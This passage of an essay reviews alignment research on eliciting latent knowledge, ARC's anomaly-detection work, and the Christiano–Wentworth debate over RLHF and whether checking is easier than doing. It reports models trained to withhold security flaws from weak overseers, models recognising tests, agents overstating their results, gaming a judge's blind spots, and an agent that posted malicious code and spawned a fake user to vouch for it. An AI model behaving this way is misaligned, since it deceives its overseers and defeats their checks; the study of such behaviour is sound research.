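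Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a closer match to ARC's vault example. Their models look for security flaws in code, report the ones that a weaker overseer would also find, and withhold the rest. A small language model, standing in for the human overseer, found about 91% of the easy flaws in the test set but only 8% of the hard ones. The strong model found 98% and 71% before the researchers trained it to withhold anything. The overseer sees only the final answers, but the researchers also read the strong model's private reasoning and confirmed that it had found flaws it didn't report. Their best version concealed what it knew much better than earlier models did under repeated questioning, so it is a harder test for methods of recovering knowledge.

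Neither experiment tests cases that people cannot check. The small overseer can't find most of the hard flaws, but the researchers took the code from public collections of known vulnerabilities and scored every answer against the record. Even so, they had to filter out some recorded labels that were ambiguous or wrong. A test on questions that nobody could check would have no answer key unless the truth came out later.

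These models also mislead in a different way from the human simulator. They have found the answer and can state it but withhold it, so the right prompt may bring it out. A human simulator isn't withholding anything, because it never translates the predictor's knowledge. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the ELK report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. A memory leak is already a human concept, so finding one that a model has concealed barely tests that mapping.

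*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to overcome the limits of the available judges. The method trains a language model under several levels of oversight, tells the model which level applies, and then asks for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. ARC had considered a similar idea among the prize entries. It objected that a model might learn how real judges behave at each level, in which case training would not determine what the model does at a level no real judge has reached. Results at levels that people can still check can't resolve that objection, though they could show whether the model extrapolates well to levels slightly above those used in training.

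### ARC's own change of direction

ARC has moved away from training reporters. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano proposed looking at why the predictor expects to see a diamond. Normally it expects one because the diamond is there. If it expects one for a different reason under some new plan, the owner should be suspicious, even without knowing the reason. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested a wide range of detectors on language models with deliberately implanted odd behaviour. Some did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

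*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that by June 2026 this idea was "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody had managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture. Since 2025, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC has concentrated on the narrower goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. For one simple type of network, with random weights and random inputs, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output from the weights and takes less computation than sampling. ARC hopes to estimate in the same way how often a model would do something catastrophic, without having to observe it first. Success would be directly relevant to cases that people cannot check, because the estimate wouldn't depend on anyone judging the model's outputs.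 ARC has spent little time so far on realistic inputs, or on defining the good behaviour to aim for.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the work as a backup in case existing methods break down. He hopes a good enough explanation of a network could reveal, for example, that the network tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

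## Christiano's defence of RLHF and the dispute over whether checking is easier than doing

Christiano wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, about a year after he and his colleagues at ARC had described a worst-case failure for every ELK strategy they knew. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train the model towards the actions they rate highly. RLHF is the most basic version of this approach, and he didn't offer it as a solution to those worst-case failures.

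Christiano expected two problems with basic RLHF, and they need different fixes. Better raters would help where consequences are hard to evaluate. They would help much less with a model that behaves well until it gets a chance to do harm, because raters would see no bad behaviour to penalise. For that problem he favoured adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make a model misbehave and train it on them.

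### Why he built the simple version first

Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for mundane reasons, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He also couldn't test the more ambitious methods he cared about, such as iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of several AI assistants and those answers train a better assistant. Amplification and debate both need a model that can learn from expensive feedback, and nobody had shown this was affordable.

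Christiano first considered a demonstration with feedback generated by a program, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use human feedback from the start. He then planned to have a language-model version by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He later judged both timelines too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

This experience shaped his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who, according to Christiano, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thinks some of those plans are hardly more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants for the raters, and that engineers get complicated things working by taking small steps. His own project took far longer than he planned but did work, which fits both views fairly well.

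### Whether RLHF hides problems

In 2022 Wentworth wrote that RLHF was actively harmful to the chances of avoiding an AI catastrophe. As a critic reconstructed his argument, training on ratings removes only the faults people can see, so researchers may believe they have solved alignment when other faults remain.

Christiano agreed that some outputs look fine but are bad. He argued, though, that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study those. They can also train a model on a weak judge's ratings and have a stronger judge check the results, which gives them realistic examples of a model misleading its overseer. Finke and colleagues later built their code-reviewing models around a similar gap between a weak overseer and a known answer. Christiano also doubted that visible faults would lead anyone to make deeper repairs. He expected a company that ran into a problem RLHF could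 fix to use RLHF at that point, or some cruder patch.

The reply is convincing about companies' incentives. It is weaker for the most capable model at any given time, because there may be no stronger judge to check it. False confidence would also do the most damage in that case.

Critics complained that RLHF research sped up AI. Christiano answered that imitating good examples worked nearly as well commercially and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He thought holding RLHF back would mostly have delayed progress and made it more abrupt later.

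### Three weak points in the case for hopelessness

Christiano conceded that if the whole approach can't work, most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF aren't real. But he found the arguments that it can't work weak in three places.

One question is whether RLHF would fail before AI can help replace it. Almost all the arguments concern systems above human level, and Christiano thought it unclear how far above.

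Christiano called the likelihood of deceptive alignment, once developers take simple countermeasures, a completely open empirical question, and he disagreed with people who treated the outcome as settled. He thought the existing arguments made deceptive alignment plausible but couldn't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. Even a 50% chance would be reason enough to stop most projects.

Christiano also thought critics underestimated how far people could improve RLHF. Better feedback and adversarial training might be enough to align modestly superhuman systems, which could then help with the harder problems. That plan requires somebody to tell good alignment research from bad.

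### Wentworth's counting argument

Christiano and Wentworth had argued about this in a 2022 comment thread. Wentworth asked readers to consider every possible ten-page document. Of those that would look like good alignment proposals to a human judge, only some would actually be good. Being good is an extra, complicated requirement, and in such a large space each requirement of that kind cuts the number of candidates exponentially. If being good depended on thirty independent yes-or-no features that the judge couldn't see, only about one convincing document in a billion would have them all right. Wentworth concluded that it is much easier to write a proposal that fools the judge than one that works.

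Christiano replied that the same argument applies to human authors and would mean that almost all alignment research written by people is persuasive but bad. He thought this was "kind of true and kind of not true". He preferred to ask how well people do when they delegate to clever but unscrupulous humans. Wentworth answered that human authors can inspect and trust their own thinking, while an AI system may think so differently that faking human-style reasoning is easier than following it.

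Christiano's main objection was that the counting argument gives the same answer however skilled the judge is, until the judge is almost perfect, which he found obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux. According to an earlier comment in the thread, fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but good work soon becomes easier as the evaluation gets longer and informed critics look for holes.

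Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, held a position between them. He agreed that people will eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. If people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, he thought RLHF should in principle be enough for a first system that does useful alignment research. Rejecting some good proposals wouldn't matter much, because the system could write more. He doubted that unaided people could reliably avoid accepting bad ones, but was fairly optimistic about people with AI assistants. He cared whether people and assistants together are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them.

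### What a better judge achieves

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are good, and the judge accepts all the good ones. The share of accepted proposals that are good then depends on how many of the 9,900 bad ones the judge also accepts.

| Share of bad proposals the judge accepts | Bad proposals accepted | Good proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
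|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 100 | 91% |

These judges are all imperfect, but they turn a mostly bad pool into a mostly good one, as Christiano's objection implies. The result depends heavily on the share of proposals that are good to begin with. If only one in a billion were good, even the strictest judge here would accept about a million bad proposals for every good one. The relevant share is how often a particular system writes something good. Counting all possible documents is a poor way to estimate it, because no author picks documents at random.

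The table's figures also depend on the system not targeting the judge's blind spots. Suppose the strictest judge misses only one rare kind of flaw, and the system learns to put that flaw into 5% of its bad proposals. The judge is as skilled as before but now accepts 495 bad proposals along with the 100 good ones, so the share of accepted proposals that are good falls from 91% to 17%. If half the bad proposals contain the flaw, that share falls to 2%.

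Training on the judge's approval doesn't automatically cause this shift. Good proposals and undetected bad ones earn the same reward, so under the formula for RLHF with a KL penalty both become more common by the same factor, and 91% of accepted proposals are still good. For a model to target the judge's blind spots, something else is needed, such as a trick that works on many questions while each good answer needs fresh insight, or an understanding of the judge, which Wentworth expects very capable models to have. The numbers therefore support Christiano's view that a skilled judge is valuable, but also Wentworth's view that a capable adversary could quickly remove that value.

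### The air-conditioner test

Christiano and Wentworth also tried to test their disagreement on portable air conditioners. A single-hose model blows hot indoor air out of the window, and warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. A second hose avoids this by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth thought buyers noticed the cold air in front of them but not the leak, so manufacturers had no reason to fix it. He expected the worst problems with AI to go unfixed for the same reason.

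Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022) set out the predictions. The measure was how much cooler the room became than the air outside. Wentworth was about 90% confident that a second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and his median guess was around 100%. Christiano expected 33–43%. He reasoned that every unit of exhaust air draws in a unit of outdoor air, so the fraction of the cooling lost is roughly

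(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature)

Wentworth attached a second hose, made of cardboard, to his own air conditioner. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports that the temperature difference rose from 20.6°F to 22.7°F on the low fan setting and from 18.7°F to 22.2°F on high. These gains of 10% and 19% were well below both predictions.

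The room was a poor place for the test because it stayed 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, possibly due to cooler neighbouring rooms. Wentworth therefore reanalysed the high-fan results using the room's temperature in this control run as the baseline. By that measure, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. The exhaust was also much cooler than Christiano had guessed, and his formula predicted gains of 75–180% when given the measured temperatures.

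But Wentworth acknowledged that he chose this analysis after seeing the results. He had also done the control run in the evening, when the outdoor temperature had dropped from 85–88°F to 82°F. Allowing for the cooler evening by subtracting the control run's 13.1°F difference from the other differences gives a gain of about 63% on high fan and 28% on low. The right correction depends on whether outdoor air or the neighbouring rooms mainly set the room's temperature, which the experiment didn't establish. Christiano said the results barely changed his estimate of the typical efficiency loss, though a commenter's point about humidity led him to raise it from 25–30% to 35–40%.

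Even a clean result would have settled little about AI. Wentworth admitted that he had cherry-picked the example, so a success would have been weak evidence that such problems are common. Commenters also disputed whether the missing hose was a mistake. One noted that the single-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F, which was cold enough for most people. Another found that only 3 of 694 models at a Dutch shop had two hoses and took this as evidence that the market meets buyers' needs. But Wentworth's theory also predicts that two-hose models would be rare, because buyers who don't notice a problem won't pay to fix it.

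### "Easier" and "easy"

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth suggested that most of his disagreement with Christiano came from a single belief he attributed to Christiano, that solutions are generally easy to verify. If that were true, delegation would work almost everywhere. Wentworth expected most of the objects in his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a pair of flip-flops, to have faults that he would pay to remove if he knew about them. He thought people who hand alignment research to AI would miss faults too, because they don't know what to look for. He gave almost no chance that Christiano was right about verification, but still thought AI might succeed at most alignment work.

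Critics replied that he had changed the claim. Christiano's slogan was that checking is easier than doing, which can be true even when both are hard. A buyer may miss a refrigerator's faults and still find it far easier to choose one than to design a better one. Critics also argued for delegating on grounds that don't depend on easy checking. Suppose people must use AI systems twice as capable as themselves to prepare for ones four times as capable. If the first systems are aligned, their help should improve the odds. If they aren't, people are already in serious trouble, and refusing their help with the remaining research is unlikely to change much.

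This objection succeeds against the household examples, but it doesn't show that delegation is safe. Wentworth answered that delegation is unsafe if people's survival depends on even one property they can't check. He suggested as examples whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether it is secretly building another AI. A critic responded that developers can catch simpler forms of deception, learn which training methods produce them and change those methods. Whether that works depends on how closely those simpler forms resemble the deception that goes undetected.

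### Proofs, bugs and open-ended research

The difficulty of checking depends partly on what the author must supply. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but it is very hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the author also supplies the two primes, the check is easy. Commenters on another of Wentworth's posts argued similarly that finding a security flaw in software can be extremely hard, but confirming one that somebody has pointed out is usually easy, and that AI assistants could point out the flaws. Another commenter objected that people need to know when no flaws remain, and confirming reported flaws one by one never establishes that.

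Mathematics now has a solution to this problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), it came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Readers can therefore trust the proof without the ability of the experts who had worked on the conjecture for years. People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what they meant. That is manageable for a conjecture, but nobody has formally stated what it means for a plan to be safe.

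Open-ended research is closer to what Christiano wants to delegate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results.

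In both studies people caught the bad work, which is mildly encouraging for Christiano. But Epoch AI could compare the models with a known human result, and Kirgis and colleagues' judges had already studied the questions themselves. A reviewer of a new alignment proposal would have neither advantage. In addition, a reviewer who relied on the overstated write-ups would have accepted work that fell far short.

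The recent experiments in which AI auditors question models that conceal knowledge have a similar limit, because the researchers already knew the answers. To test Leike's claim more directly, researchers could give a weak overseer a mix of real and invented security flaws, each with a persuasive explanation, and count how often it tells them apart.

gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records an August 2026 debate between Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models. Yudkowsky expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

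### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano, now a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has become much more worried about the near future. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he told a Toronto audience an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed and skipped precautions that would slow them down. On the current course, he saw roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

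By Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano still expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the Toronto lectures, described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure".

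Christiano's examples in Toronto were close to the behaviour Wentworth had warned about. Christiano says in Gibbs's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026) that models can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. He also described a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, the agent then created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. This is a real case of an AI system deceiving someone who stood between it and its task, but it doesn't show that RLHF caused the behaviour or that the agent wanted high ratings.

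Christiano's forecasts also cast doubt on his 2023 argument about timing. He had hoped that AI would become useful for alignment research well before RLHF failed. If AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within months, people may have very little time to use that help. He told Patel that people would quite likely lose control at some point during such a rapid change. In Patel's summary, the remaining hope is that AI systems will work out how to align their successors during the change. People would then have to decide very quickly which of the systems' proposals to trust.
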